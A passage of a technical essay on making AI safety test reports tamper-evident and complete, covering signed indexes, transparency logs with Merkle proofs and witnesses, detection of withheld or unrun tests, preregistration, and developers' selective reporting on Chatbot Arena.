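D should therefore leave A's envelope unchanged and issue a short, separate attestation. Its subject would be the digest of A's report and its claim type would be "received". In the claim, D would give the date and state that it had not checked the result. A party that had repeated A's test could use a different type, such as "reproduced", and attach its figures. The customer's rules can then treat the two types differently, although rules that only count signers' names would still treat them the same.

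### A signed index

One party can collect the attestations about M and sign an index of their digests. A customer with the index can tell if a listed attestation is missing or altered. The issuers don't have to coordinate with each other. They send their attestations to the keeper of the index, who can add B's attestation without anyone changing C's.

The manifest of M's files works the same way, but A can be sure that it has listed every file in M, whereas the keeper of an index may not know about every report. The keeper can also leave one out on purpose. If A keeps the index and lists only its own report and C's, the customer gets the same selection that the sales department made, except that it is now signed. D or a trade body would be a better keeper than A, but could also leave reports out.

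Old indexes are also a risk. An honest index from 2 May would list C's report but not B's, which didn't exist yet. If the sales department sends that index in June, its signature will still be valid. Each index should have a date and a running number, and customers should get the latest one directly from the keeper.

SLSA has a related format, the verification summary, in which a verifier signs a statement that a product passed or failed a certain policy. In version 0.2, the summary also lists the digests of the attestations the verifier used, but other attestations may exist. Version 1 lets a verifier rely on existing summaries for a product's components instead of checking each component's records again. If the first verifier overlooked an attestation, later summaries that rely on that verifier's summary can miss it too.

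### One joint text

The tightest link is a single document that all the parties write and sign. A DSSE envelope can hold several signatures over the same content. Removing B's 21% would then invalidate A's and C's signatures as well as B's.

The signatures sit side by side in the envelope and none covers the others, so one can be removed without invalidating the rest. If someone removes B's, software that requires only one valid signature still accepts the document. The signed text should therefore name everyone who is supposed to sign, and the customer's rules should require all of their signatures.

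The larger problem is that the parties must agree on the wording. A might want a sentence about the filter it changed on 3 May, and B might refuse to sign anything that blames the filter for B's result. Nobody can publish until they settle this. Any party can hold up the others' findings by withholding its signature, and in the example D's silence alone would block the document indefinitely. The parties could go ahead without D, but then they would have to decide who may be left out, and B would be an obvious candidate for exclusion.

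### Comparing the methods

| Method | Deletion or alteration it exposes | Coordination it needs | Who can exclude others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject | Nothing beyond what each report's own signature exposes | Agreement on how to identify the model | No issuer, though whoever passes the reports on can drop one |
| Citing an earlier attestation | Removal or alteration of the cited attestation, for readers of the later one | The later issuer needs a copy of the earlier attestation | Nobody, but later issuers choose what to cite |
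| Single chain | Removal, alteration or reordering of anything before the last entry the reader has | Every issuer must know the latest entry | The gatekeeper or, without one, anyone who builds on an older entry |
| Countersignature | Replacement of a report by its own issuer; deletion, if the countersignature travels separately | Two parties | The countersigner, if relying parties insist on its signature |
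| Signed index | Removal or alteration of anything listed | Every issuer sends its attestations to one keeper | The keeper |
| Joint text | Removal or alteration of any part; a missing signature, if the text names its signers | Everyone agrees on one text | Every signer, by refusing |

Issuers can combine these methods. For M, a joint text would suit the test plan much better than the results. In early April there are no findings to argue about, so A, B, C and D could probably agree on the plan and all sign it. Each would keep a copy with all four signatures, so A could not later produce a version without B and D. The reports could stay independent. Each would have E as its subject and cite P, which requires nobody's consent, so no rival could delay them.

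This still depends on the customer receiving a report that cites P. A could leave P out of its own report. If the sales department sent only that report, the customer would have no sign that a plan existed and would need another place to look for one.

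## What does a shared log add, and who checks the log?

If A, B and C enter their attestations in a shared log, a customer can look up all of them, even if A's sales department sends only A's report. A log is a record that its operator can add entries to, but nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. For each attestation, the operator returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the attestation is in the log. The customer now depends on the operator, so much of a log's design is meant to let outsiders detect cheating by the operator.

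### Eight entries in a tree

Suppose the log holds these invented entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The log's own rules for admitting attestations |
| 2 | A's registration of M |
| 3 | A's test plan |
| 4 | A's report on M |
| 5 | A report on another company's model |
| 6 | C's report on M, entered on 1 May |
| 7 | Another report on another model |
| 8 | B's report on M, entered on 15 May |

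The operator hashes each entry to get digests h₁ to h₈. It joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one digest is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last digest is its root.

- Pairs: h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂), and likewise h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈
- Fours: h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄) and h₅₋₈ = H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)
- Root: T₈ = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

The operator signs T₈ together with the number of entries. To prove that B's report is entry 8, it supplies three digests: h₇, h₅₆ and h₁₋₄. Anyone who has B's report can then check the proof:

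1. Hash the report to get h₈.
2. Join h₇ and h₈ and hash them to get h₇₈.
3. Join h₅₆ and h₇₈ and hash them to get h₅₋₈.
4. Join h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈, hash them, and compare the result with the signed root.

This is an inclusion proof. To fake one for a report that is not in the tree, the operator would have to find other digests that lead to the same root, which is not feasible. Birkholz and colleagues print a sample receipt that is also for the last of eight entries and contains three digests.

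Each digest in the proof covers all the entries in one branch, so the proof grows by only one digest when the log doubles in size. A log of eight (2³) entries needs three digests, and a log of a million needs about twenty, since a million is slightly less than 2²⁰. Twenty SHA-256 digests take up 640 bytes.

### Checking that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof covers one entry in one version of the log. The customer also needs to know that the operator has not altered or dropped anything since an earlier version. Suppose the customer saved the root on 2 May, when the log had six entries. That root was T₆ = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₆). In June the operator presents T₈ and supplies h₁₋₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The customer makes two calculations:

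- H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₆) must equal the old root, T₆.
- H(h₁₋₄ ‖ H(h₅₆ ‖ h₇₈)) must equal the new root, T₈.

Both roots are computed from the same h₁₋₄ and h₅₆, so the first six entries of the new log are the six entries of the old one, in the same order. This is called a consistency proof. If the operator had deleted C's report, no set of digests would have produced both roots. The customer needs only the old root and the old log's size, not the entries or a copy of the old log.

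The tree also prevents the accidental forks that can occur in a single chain, because the operator decides where each entry goes and issuers do not need to know which entry is latest.

Neither proof shows what else is in the log. The customer has to search for B's report, and an operator who runs the search page can leave that report out of the results. Somebody, known as a monitor, therefore has to download every entry, recompute the root and compare it with the signed root. One honest monitor with its own search page can serve many customers.

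### Where the method comes from

Web browsers have relied on logs of this kind for years. In 2011 intruders compromised DigiNotar, a Dutch certification authority, which then issued fraudulent website certificates. Browsers accepted them because the signatures were valid, and website owners had no list to check for certificates issued in their names. Google engineers began work that year on a remedy, Certificate Transparency. Google launched the first log in March 2013, and the standard appeared that June.

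The system works like this:

1. A certification authority sends a preliminary version of a new certificate to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time, at most 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the promises into the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that has too few of them. Chrome wants two for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one.
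5. Website owners, or monitoring services that work for them, read the logs and look for certificates that the owners never requested.

Browsers introduced the logging requirement in stages. Google found that Symantec, then a certification authority, had issued 187 certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, and from June 2016 Chrome required Symantec to log all new certificates. Chrome extended the requirement to every authority in April 2018, and desktop Firefox adopted it in February 2025.

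A log of reports on AI models would lack two advantages that certificate logs have. First, a certificate is useless until a browser accepts it, so a few browser makers could make logging compulsory for the whole web. A's customers don't rely on any comparable group of programs to accept a safety report. Second, a website's owner knows which certificates it requested, so it can immediately recognise a false one. A monitor that reads the entries on M can detect that B's 21% is far from C's 12%, but it can't tell which figure is wrong.

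### From signed statement to receipt

SCITT extends the method to signed statements about any product. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) approved the standard on 1 October 2025 and, as the record for Birkholz and colleagues shows, published it in June 2026 as RFC 9943. It calls the log's operator a transparency service. C would register its report in five steps:

1. C identifies itself to the operator. The standard leaves the method to each operator.
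2. The operator verifies C's signature and checks that the signed header names an issuer and a subject.
3. The operator applies its registration policy, the rules that determine which attestations it admits.
4. The operator adds the report to the log.
5. The operator returns a receipt, which is an inclusion proof with the operator's signature, and C attaches it to the report.

C can keep the in-toto content of its report, but it must replace the DSSE envelope with COSE, the format SCITT requires. A customer who has the operator's public key can check the receipt offline. The receipt is slightly stronger than the promise in a web certificate, because a SCITT operator must add the statement to the log before releasing the receipt.

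The operator doesn't endorse the report by registering it, and may be unable to read it, since SCITT treats the content as opaque and lets C encrypt it. The standard also lets a customer check only the receipt and skip C's own signature, but the customer then relies on the operator to have checked C's key properly.

A party other than the issuer can submit a report. If B never registers its report but C has a copy, C can register it, as long as the operator accepts C as a client. B's signature still identifies B as the issuer.

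The order of entries in the log may differ from the order in which the issuers signed them. Birkholz and colleagues warn relying parties not to assume that the two match unless the log's policy promises it. A could sign its report in March and register it in June, after reading everyone else's. The log would show only that the report existed by June. If C's report precedes B's in the log, that doesn't show that B had read C's. To prove that it wrote its report before seeing C's, A must register its report before C's comes out.

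### One subject for several issuers

Birkholz and colleagues designed SCITT for single-issuer statements. Each envelope has one issuer and one signature, and the issuer chooses the subject identifier. The standard notes that different issuers "might agree" to use the same identifier so that relying parties can collect all the statements about one product. It doesn't require them to, and the log operator doesn't check whether they do.

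Suppose C puts E, the digest of A's registration entry, in the subject field of its header, and B writes "Model M, May version" there. A search for E then finds only C's report, even if B has also put E in the in-toto content, because SCITT groups statements by the subject field in the header. The standard suggests that relying parties can use this field to ensure completeness. For M, this works only if every issuer has put E in that field and registered its report.

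The test plan is a good place for A, B, C and D to agree to put E into the subject field. SCITT's envelope has room for only one signature, so they could not register the plan as one document signed by all four. Each would instead register the same text under its own name with the same subject, and the four log entries would show that all four parties agreed to it.

Even if issuers agree on E, anyone the log's policy admits can register a report with E as its subject, including someone who has never used M. Customers therefore still have to choose which issuers to trust.

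### Two versions of one log

All these proofs are checked against a root that the operator has signed, and an operator can sign more than one root. An operator that wants to help A could show B a log in which B's report is entry 8, and show A's customers a log without that report. B's receipt would verify, and so would everything in the log that A's customers see. Security researchers call this a split view, which is a form of equivocation.

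At first the operator only has to show the customers the old log of seven entries, which is genuine but out of date. The two versions start to conflict when the next attestation arrives. If an unrelated report comes in on 20 May, it becomes entry 9 in B's version and entry 8 in the customers' version. From then on, no consistency proof can connect the two, and the operator has to keep each reader on the same version for as long as the log exists. Anyone who gets a signed root from each version has proof that the operator cheated.

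SCITT forbids split views. Birkholz and colleagues require receipts to support inclusion proofs, but they let the operator decide whether to offer consistency proofs, which help detect split views. A relying party should probably avoid a log that doesn't offer consistency proofs.

#### Comparison between users

Two readers can compare the size and root of the log that each has seen. If the sizes match, the roots must match. If the sizes differ, the readers ask the operator for a consistency proof. This takes almost no effort, but it reveals a split only if the two readers have been shown different versions of the log. A's customers may know only one another, and they all have the same version. A customer in direct contact with B could ask for B's report instead. In practice, the comparison would have to go through someone that both A's customers and B use, such as a monitor.

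#### Witnesses

A witness is an outside party that keeps the latest root it has seen. The operator sends each new root to the witness with a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the new log extends the old one. A's customers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. A witness doesn't need to read any reports, since it has to store only one root and one number.

An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting versions, while a witness that colludes with the operator may sign both. Suppose there are n witnesses, of whom f collude, and every reader requires signatures from k of the n. The two versions together need 2k signatures. The honest witnesses can supply n − f and the colluding ones 2f, which makes n + f. The operator can therefore maintain a split view only if f is at least 2k − n. For five witnesses this gives:

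| Signatures required | Colluding witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from a simple majority, three of the five witnesses, is a poor choice, because one dishonest witness can sign both versions of the log while the operator shows each version to two of the four honest ones. Requiring four of five is much safer and still works if one witness is unavailable. This assumes that everyone uses the same list of witnesses. If A's customers rely on one set and B relies on an entirely different set, the operator can send a different version to each without any witness colluding.

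Witnesses must also actually be independent. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026) proposes an experimental protocol for recording decisions that AI systems make in operation, with witnesses for its chains of records. A verifier may count a witness as independent only if the witness has a different accepted identity and a different key from the party that produced the records, and the verifier's own policy accepts it as independent. Different keys alone are not enough because one party can control several. For the log on M, witnesses should pass the same test against the operator and against each other. If five witnesses all get their funding from A, they should perhaps count as closer to one witness than to five.

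Abak's witnesses sign the time as well as the chain's identity, its length, and the number and digest of its latest record. For a log, a signed time would help against an operator who keeps showing customers the seven old entries. Customers can insist on a signature from the past week, and an honest witness that has already signed for eight entries will not sign for seven again.

#### Registration in several logs

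B can also register its report with two operators, which SCITT allows, and attach both receipts to the report. Both operators would then have to cheat to hide the report, but this helps only customers who search both logs. A difference between the logs isn't always a sign of fraud, because each operator admits attestations under its own policy. But if a customer finds B's report in the second log and gets the first operator's receipt from B, the receipt shows that the first operator had registered the report too. If the customer's search of the first log didn't return the report, either the search was incomplete or the operator showed the customer a different version of the log.

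### Who should run the log?

If the witnesses are sound, no operator can rewrite the log unnoticed. The operator still decides whom to admit and whether to keep the service running, and these powers distinguish the candidates for that role.

The developers could run the log jointly. They have the money and the engineers, and A's rivals would watch A closely. Certificate Transparency is a precedent: browser makers and certification authorities run many of its logs, even though the logs exist to expose the authorities' own certificates. The danger is that developers also share interests. B would want its report on M in the log, but A and B might both prefer to keep out an evaluator like C, which could soon embarrass either of them. High fees or a demanding technical test for new issuers would keep C out without an open refusal.

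A neutral body, such as a foundation or a university, has less reason to exclude anyone. But if developers fund it, they have influence over it, and if they stop, it may have to close. In a September 2025 review of the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, Mohamed Boucadair asked what happens if a transparency service is no longer available. Receipts already in circulation could still be checked, because that doesn't involve the operator, but no one could search for B's report unless a monitor had kept a full copy of the log.

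A government has steadier funding and, if the legislature agrees, can compel developers to register. But it is likely to have an institute like D that reports on models, in which case one part of the government would keep the record of what another part did or failed to do. It may also want to withhold some reports for security reasons. Foreign developers might reasonably refuse to depend on its log, and their own governments might set up rival logs.

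A neutral operator with witnesses from all sides looks like the best of these arrangements. If the developers, a government institute and a consumer group each act as a witness, the operator needs help from parties with opposed interests to maintain a split view. A second log run by a different kind of operator would give B an alternative if the first operator refused its entries.

### Who admits the issuers?

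An operator needs a list of the certificates or other credentials it accepts as proof of an issuer's identity. SCITT requires the operator to record this list and its registration policy in the log. The operator may change either at any time, but it must apply the latest version in the log and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks on every attestation it admits. If the operator removed B's credentials from the list on 10 May to keep out the report due on 15 May, everyone could see the change.

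This safeguard has a gap because the operator can turn B away when B first identifies itself, a step the standard doesn't cover. Such a refusal leaves no entry. The log's rules should require the operator to give B a signed refusal with reasons, which B could publish or register elsewhere. Published lists seem to need checking too, since several web certificate logs have published inconsistent lists of the authorities they accept.

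#### California's register of AI auditors

An operator could base some of its admission decisions on a public register. On 9 September 2026, California enacted a law to create one. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and give each auditor a unique registration number. From that date, nobody may conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a developer needs to comply with state law. The agency can remove an auditor for violations, but only after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest them.

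If C had a registration number, the log's operator could require C's certificate to include it, and a customer could look C up, read its description of its methods and check whether it was still registered. The statute doesn't mention signing keys, so somebody would have to connect the number to C's key. The agency could perhaps do this under its power to make regulations. Otherwise, a certification authority could check the number before issuing the certificate.

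The law also requires a registered auditor to sign and date a statement that it followed the rules, and to describe any material gaps in its access and anything in the audit's scope that it didn't assess. These details would improve any attestation. But the auditor delivers the report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish or log the report. A's sales department could still choose what to send to customers.

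A shared log works better if it shows customers, beside each issuer's name, whether that issuer is a registered auditor than if it admits only registered auditors. The statute bars auditors with a business interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which would probably rule out B as an auditor of M. A log limited to registered auditors would then contain C's 12% but not B's 21%. A government institute like D might not register, so its results could be missing too.

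#### Independent verification organisations

California enacted a companion law the same day. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text, under which the same agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing model risks. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the scheme a voluntary framework, and the law states that no developer has to engage such an organisation.

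For a log, the designation would be a stronger signal than a registration number, because the agency will assess an applicant's competence and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and must consider cybersecurity lapses as possible grounds. Carelessly losing a signing key would be an obvious example.

The law's working groups may be its most useful part for linking reports. They must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and they will help the agency identify standards. They could agree on a subject identifier for each model and a common format for safety results. The law doesn't require them to do this, but few other bodies bring the competitors together with a public agency.

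### Stolen keys

Suppose a thief copies C's signing key on 10 June and uses it to sign a report, dated 1 May, that M gave unsafe answers in only 2 of 200 runs. C announces the theft and revokes the key, telling everyone to stop accepting signatures made with it. Without a log, customers can't tell the forgery from the genuine report and may have to discard both.

Abak adopts this strict rule. If a key is on the revoked list today, AIREP no longer treats any record signed with it as authenticated, whatever its date, because a thief can write any date. Abak notes that accepting older records would require an independent source of time. A log can provide one. C's real report has been in the log since 1 May, and witnesses have signed roots that cover it. The forgery can't have entered the log before 10 June. Customers can keep everything registered before the theft and reject everything registered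 after it, although C may not know exactly when the thief got the key.

Theft of the operator's key is more serious, because the thief can sign receipts for reports that are not in the log. While the draft by Birkholz and colleagues was under review, Erik Kline asked what the owner of a compromised key should do beyond announcing the compromise. The published standard leaves revocation methods out of scope, but it allows an operator to roll the log back to a point before the compromise, adopt a new key and issue new receipts from there.

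Witnesses limit what the thief can do, since customers who require witness signatures will reject a root signed with the stolen key alone. But witnesses also complicate the recovery. If the operator rolls the log back to 12 May, B's report of 15 May drops out, and B has to register it again. A witness that has signed a later root can't distinguish this rollback from a deliberate deletion of B's report, so it should refuse to sign the shortened log until the operator publicly explains the rollback. A dishonest operator could invent a theft to get rid of a report, so monitors should keep the discarded entries and check that every genuine one returns to the log.

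## How can anyone tell that a report is missing?

A well-witnessed log keeps every report that enters it, but it can't include a report that nobody submits. The customer for M is missing two reports. B's report is in the log, but A's sales department didn't send it to the customer. D's report was due on 1 June and isn't in the log, so the customer can't tell whether D ever wrote one.

### Four ways for a report to be missing

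1. The issuer signed the report, but somebody withheld it from this reader. This happened to B's report.
2. The tester wrote the report but never signed it. D's staff may have finished a draft that D's director refused to approve.
3. The tester ran the test but didn't write it up. A may have run the test several times and reported one result.
4. The tester never ran the test. D may never have received access to M.

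How much evidence a missing report leaves depends on how far the work got. If the report was signed, other issuers may have cited its digest, and a log may hold it. An unsigned draft usually leaves no trace outside the tester's office. A test run leaves traces with whoever serves the model. If B tests M through A's interface, A can count B's requests, and 1,000 requests would need an explanation if B reported only 200 runs. But nobody outside A sees the tests that A runs on its own servers. A test that never happened leaves at most a refused request for access.

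### Numbered chains and the lost last entry

An issuer can number its attestations so that a gap in the numbers reveals a missing one. Suppose A has signed four about M:

1. The registration
2. The test plan
3. A's own report
4. A notice that A relaxed an output filter on 3 May

A customer who receives entries 1, 2 and 4 knows that entry 3 exists and can ask for it. But if entry 4 is the last one and is withheld, the customer sees no gap and cannot tell that anything is missing. The last entry is often the most important, because it may correct or withdraw an earlier one.

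A needs a separate series for each model. If A used one series for all models, customers for M would see a gap wherever A had reported on another model, and would soon ignore gaps. Each entry should also contain the digest of the one before it, or A could sign two different versions of entry 3 and send them to different customers.

A witness can let customers detect a missing last entry by signing the head of the chain, which consists of the number and digest of the latest entry. A customer who has entries 1 to 3 and a head from 1 June that ends at entry 4 knows that entry 4 is missing. An old head, like an old index, would still verify, so customers should get the latest head directly from the witness.

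Numbers and heads cover only what an issuer has signed, so unsigned drafts and discarded test runs have no number. C could instead assign a number when it starts a test and later close that entry with a result or an explanation. Everyone could then see any entry that stays open. This practice depends on C's honesty, because C could do a trial run first and open an entry only if it liked the outcome.

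### Expected sets

The more general method is to decide in advance which reports should exist. Let X(t) be the set of reports due by date t, and F(t) the set that a reader has found by then. The missing reports are those in X(t) but not in F(t). For M, the test plan supplies X, and a search of the log gives F:

| Date (invented) | Due from | Found in the log from | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 May | C | C | None |
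| 16 May | B, C | B, C | None |
| 2 June | B, C, D | B, C | D |

The customer should also make this comparison with the reports in the sales department's envelope. On 2 June the envelope lacks B's and D's reports, while the log lacks only D's, so the customer knows that the sales department withheld B's.

The result for D shows only that D missed its deadline, so the plan should require D to sign a short statement if it has no report to publish. D could state that A refused access, that D is withholding the result for security reasons, or that D needs until 1 July. If D says A refused access, A can sign a reply. If D signs nothing, it has at least broken a commitment.

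Each item on the list has to identify the tester, the model, the prompts and settings, the number of runs, the deadline and the log where the report will appear. Otherwise C could test M on easier prompts and still count as having reported.

A plan can also fix in advance how to interpret the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, requires developers to describe what evidence would have changed their conclusions. For full credit, they must also state whether they preregistered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. Suppose A had written in April that a rate above 15% would require new safeguards. After B's result of 21%, A would find it hard to claim that the right threshold had been 25%.

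| Method | Signed but withheld from this reader | Written but unsigned | Run but not written up | Never run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered chain | Detects it, unless it is the last entry | No | No | No |
| Recent witnessed head | Detects it, including the last entry | No | No | No |
| Registration of each test before it starts | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it, if the tester registers every run | Only if the tester had registered the test |
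| Expected set with deadlines | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it, except for extra runs | Detects it, if the test was on the list |

An expected set covers the most cases, but it can't distinguish an unsigned draft from a test that never ran. It also misses unplanned runs, so it works best with registration.

### Who writes the list?

A wrote the plan for M and could have left D out of it. The comparison on 2 June would then have found nothing missing, and M would have looked fully tested. A would not have had to hide any documents, because none would have mentioned D.

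Developers choose their testers. Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). If Anthropic alone had written the list of expected tests, it could have left out the institute's test, and a reader checking reports against the list would have found none missing.

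A second list, of everyone who should appear in the plan, can reliably reveal omissions only if somebody outside A's control supplies it, because A could leave the same names off a list it controlled. The supplier could be the testers themselves or the author of a general rule.

If testers supply it, each one registers its engagement in the log as soon as it agrees to test M. D's entry would give the test, the number of runs and the date of 1 June, and A could not remove the entry by editing its own plan. A tester that A turned away could register its request and A's refusal. But A's contract may forbid testers to disclose their work on M, and a tester that wants to avoid committing itself can choose not to register. Registration also doesn't help with testers that neither asked for access nor were offered it.

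A rule can define a list before anybody knows what will be on it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) gives an example. (p-hacking means trying many analyses and reporting the one that gives the desired result.) The researchers first ran 11 configurations of two tasks on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they preregistered their method and a rule for choosing future models. The rule covered mid-tier conversational models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that were released after that date and listed on OpenRouter, excluding "mini" and other special-purpose versions. Six models later qualified. None of them existed when the rule was written, so the researchers could not have tested them in advance and kept only those that gave the results they wanted. Anyone with the release dates can apply the rule and check that all six appear in the results.

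That rule selected models, and the researchers did all the testing. A rule for M would also have to select the testers. For example, a regulator could randomly choose two evaluators from a public register whenever a developer puts a new model on sale. A might still influence who gets on the register, but it couldn't drop an evaluator because it expected a bad result.

### A complete search of an incomplete log

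Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a shared subject helps ensure completeness. This is consistent with their warning about selective registration only if "completeness" refers to statements that somebody has registered. A search for the subject E on 2 June finds A's three or four attestations and the reports from B and C. It would return the same entries if D had found something alarming and withheld it, or if nobody had asked D for a test.

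The standard also allows for logs that can prove non-inclusion, meaning that the log contains no matching entry. This would stop a dishonest operator from leaving a registered report by D out of its search results. If D hadn't registered a report, the proof wouldn't show why.

If customers reject reports without a receipt, A has a good reason to register its own 10%. But this gives nobody a reason to register a report that A never intends to show customers.

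The browser rule behind Certificate Transparency works because a website has to present its certificate to every visitor, whereas A can sell M without showing anyone an unfavourable report. If B's 21% result is missing from both the log and the envelope, everything A sells still works.

A buyer can get some of a browser's leverage by accepting M only if the log contains every report on the expected list, or a signed explanation for each missing one. A would then lose the sale if B's report were withheld, and would have a reason to press D for an answer. But D could also block M by staying silent, so the rule needs a fallback, such as accepting A's evidence that it gave D access in time, followed by a fixed waiting period.

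### The missing scores on Chatbot Arena

Selective reporting has affected Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known public rankings of AI models. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test several private variants of a model and publish the score of only one.

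The researchers collected about 5,800 of these contests from the live site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate vision leaderboard raises Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

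The leaderboard did not show that any scores were unpublished. Singh and colleagues could detect the variants only because the tests took place on a public website, where outsiders could sample them. They could not have counted tests run on Meta's own servers.

#### How much does the best of 27 gain?

Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good variants, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard error s. On average, the highest score will be about 2.0s above the variants' true level.

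An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an estimate of s. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, s is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equal variants would gain about 22 points from luck alone. That gain would probably be worth several places, since four other models ranked between the two copies, which were only 17 points apart.

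Real variants differ in quality, so picking the best partly means picking a better model. Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models in between. Readers who see only the higher score can't tell how much of it comes from quality and how much from luck.

The paper's simulations are less reliable. Its summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but its main text gives about 50 points for 20. These can't both come from the same simulation, because adding variants never lowers the expected maximum. LMArena, which runs the site, disputed the claim of 100 points or more in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and objected that the original plot's numbers were unrelated to Chatbot Arena. The estimate of 22 points uses neither simulation.

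According to The Decoder, LMArena also denies that submitting many variants automatically gives a developer an advantage. It publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases, a policy designed to stop developers from just reporting their highest score. If the site rescored the released variant using only new votes, the gain from luck would disappear, but the developer would still have chosen its model using information that competitors lacked. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's answer skipped the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and quietly retract all but the best. He added that the hidden scores would have helped outsiders judge how well those companies were doing.

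The same arithmetic applies to M. Suppose M's true rate of unsafe answers is the 12% that C found. If the 200 runs are independent, each full test gives 24 unsafe answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.6. If A ran the full test 27 times and published the lowest count, it could expect to report about 15 of 200, or 7.5%. The lowest of just three tests would average about 20, the number A reported. A may well have tested M only once, since a single honest test would give 20 or fewer more than a fifth of the time. A's signed report would look the same whether A ran one test or three.

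Repeated testing can also create a false appearance of progress. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulate a market in which a developer's published score is always its highest so far. They assume this to imitate how companies report, so it isn't a finding. Under that assumption, a developer whose model never improved would still appear to make progress, because lucky results would raise its published score and unlucky ones would never lower it.

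Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Publishing every score is more important for detecting omissions, because a developer limited to three variants could still hide two of the three scores if the site didn't publish them all.

### Registering a test before it runs

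Outside a public leaderboard, testers have to declare a test before they know its result. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how language models handle conflicting information, recorded the system, data files, scoring program and hypotheses for each external test in one file, with SHA-256 digests, before the test produced any output. The researchers then ran the test once. When they found a measurement flaw elsewhere in the study, they amended the plan for their third test, dated the amendment and stated that nobody had yet read an answer or a score from that test. A dated amendment lets planners correct mistakes without concealing the original plan.

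A digest alone doesn't show when somebody computed it, so C should register its plan in the log before starting. Even then, nobody can tell from that plan whether C had others that it never registered.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) proposes a protocol for auditing AI agents that claim to have made scientific discoveries, which counts abandoned audits against the developer. Any such audit could confirm a discovery by luck, so the protocol fixes the total chance of this in advance. Each audit uses up its share of the total as soon as it starts, even if nobody finishes it. For example, a total of 5% could cover five audits at 1% each. A developer that abandoned four disappointing audits would have only 1% left for the fifth, and would need much stronger evidence than if it had planned a single audit at 5%. The method requires somebody other than the developer to record when each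 audit starts.

Central testing solves that problem. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, propose a contest in which each developer submits one frozen model before anyone outside the organising committee has seen the tasks. The organisers publish a digest of the encrypted tasks, run every model with the same software, and release the tasks afterwards. A developer can't submit 27 variants and keep the best, and the organisers know which scores should exist. They should publish the list of entrants before they score anything, so that a developer with a poor result can't persuade them to hide its entry. Developers of closed models would commit only to a version of their service, so the organisers would still have to trust them to serve that version.

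A simpler measure is to ask developers about unreported tests, as Reuel and colleagues do in their reporting scheme. A developer should disclose whether it tested earlier versions without reporting the results, which audiences received results at each stage, and what legal or strategic constraints limited publication. It should also disclose any digest of a plan that it has not published. A could answer falsely, but an explicit answer would still be useful. If A signs the sentence "We ran this test on M once" and a former employee later produces the records of two more tests, A has made a false statement. If its report had never mentioned the number of tests, A could claim that nobody had asked.

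### Control over what evaluators publish

Plans and deadlines are of little use if the tester isn't free to publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the negotiations as saying that both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

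Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, however, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

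The claims about the negotiations come from anonymous sources, and the negotiations were still changing. The evidence for contractual restrictions is firmer because Reuters saw a contract. Reuters reported that language AI companies already use in certain contracts can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. How much evaluators can publish then depends on what counts as confidential. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

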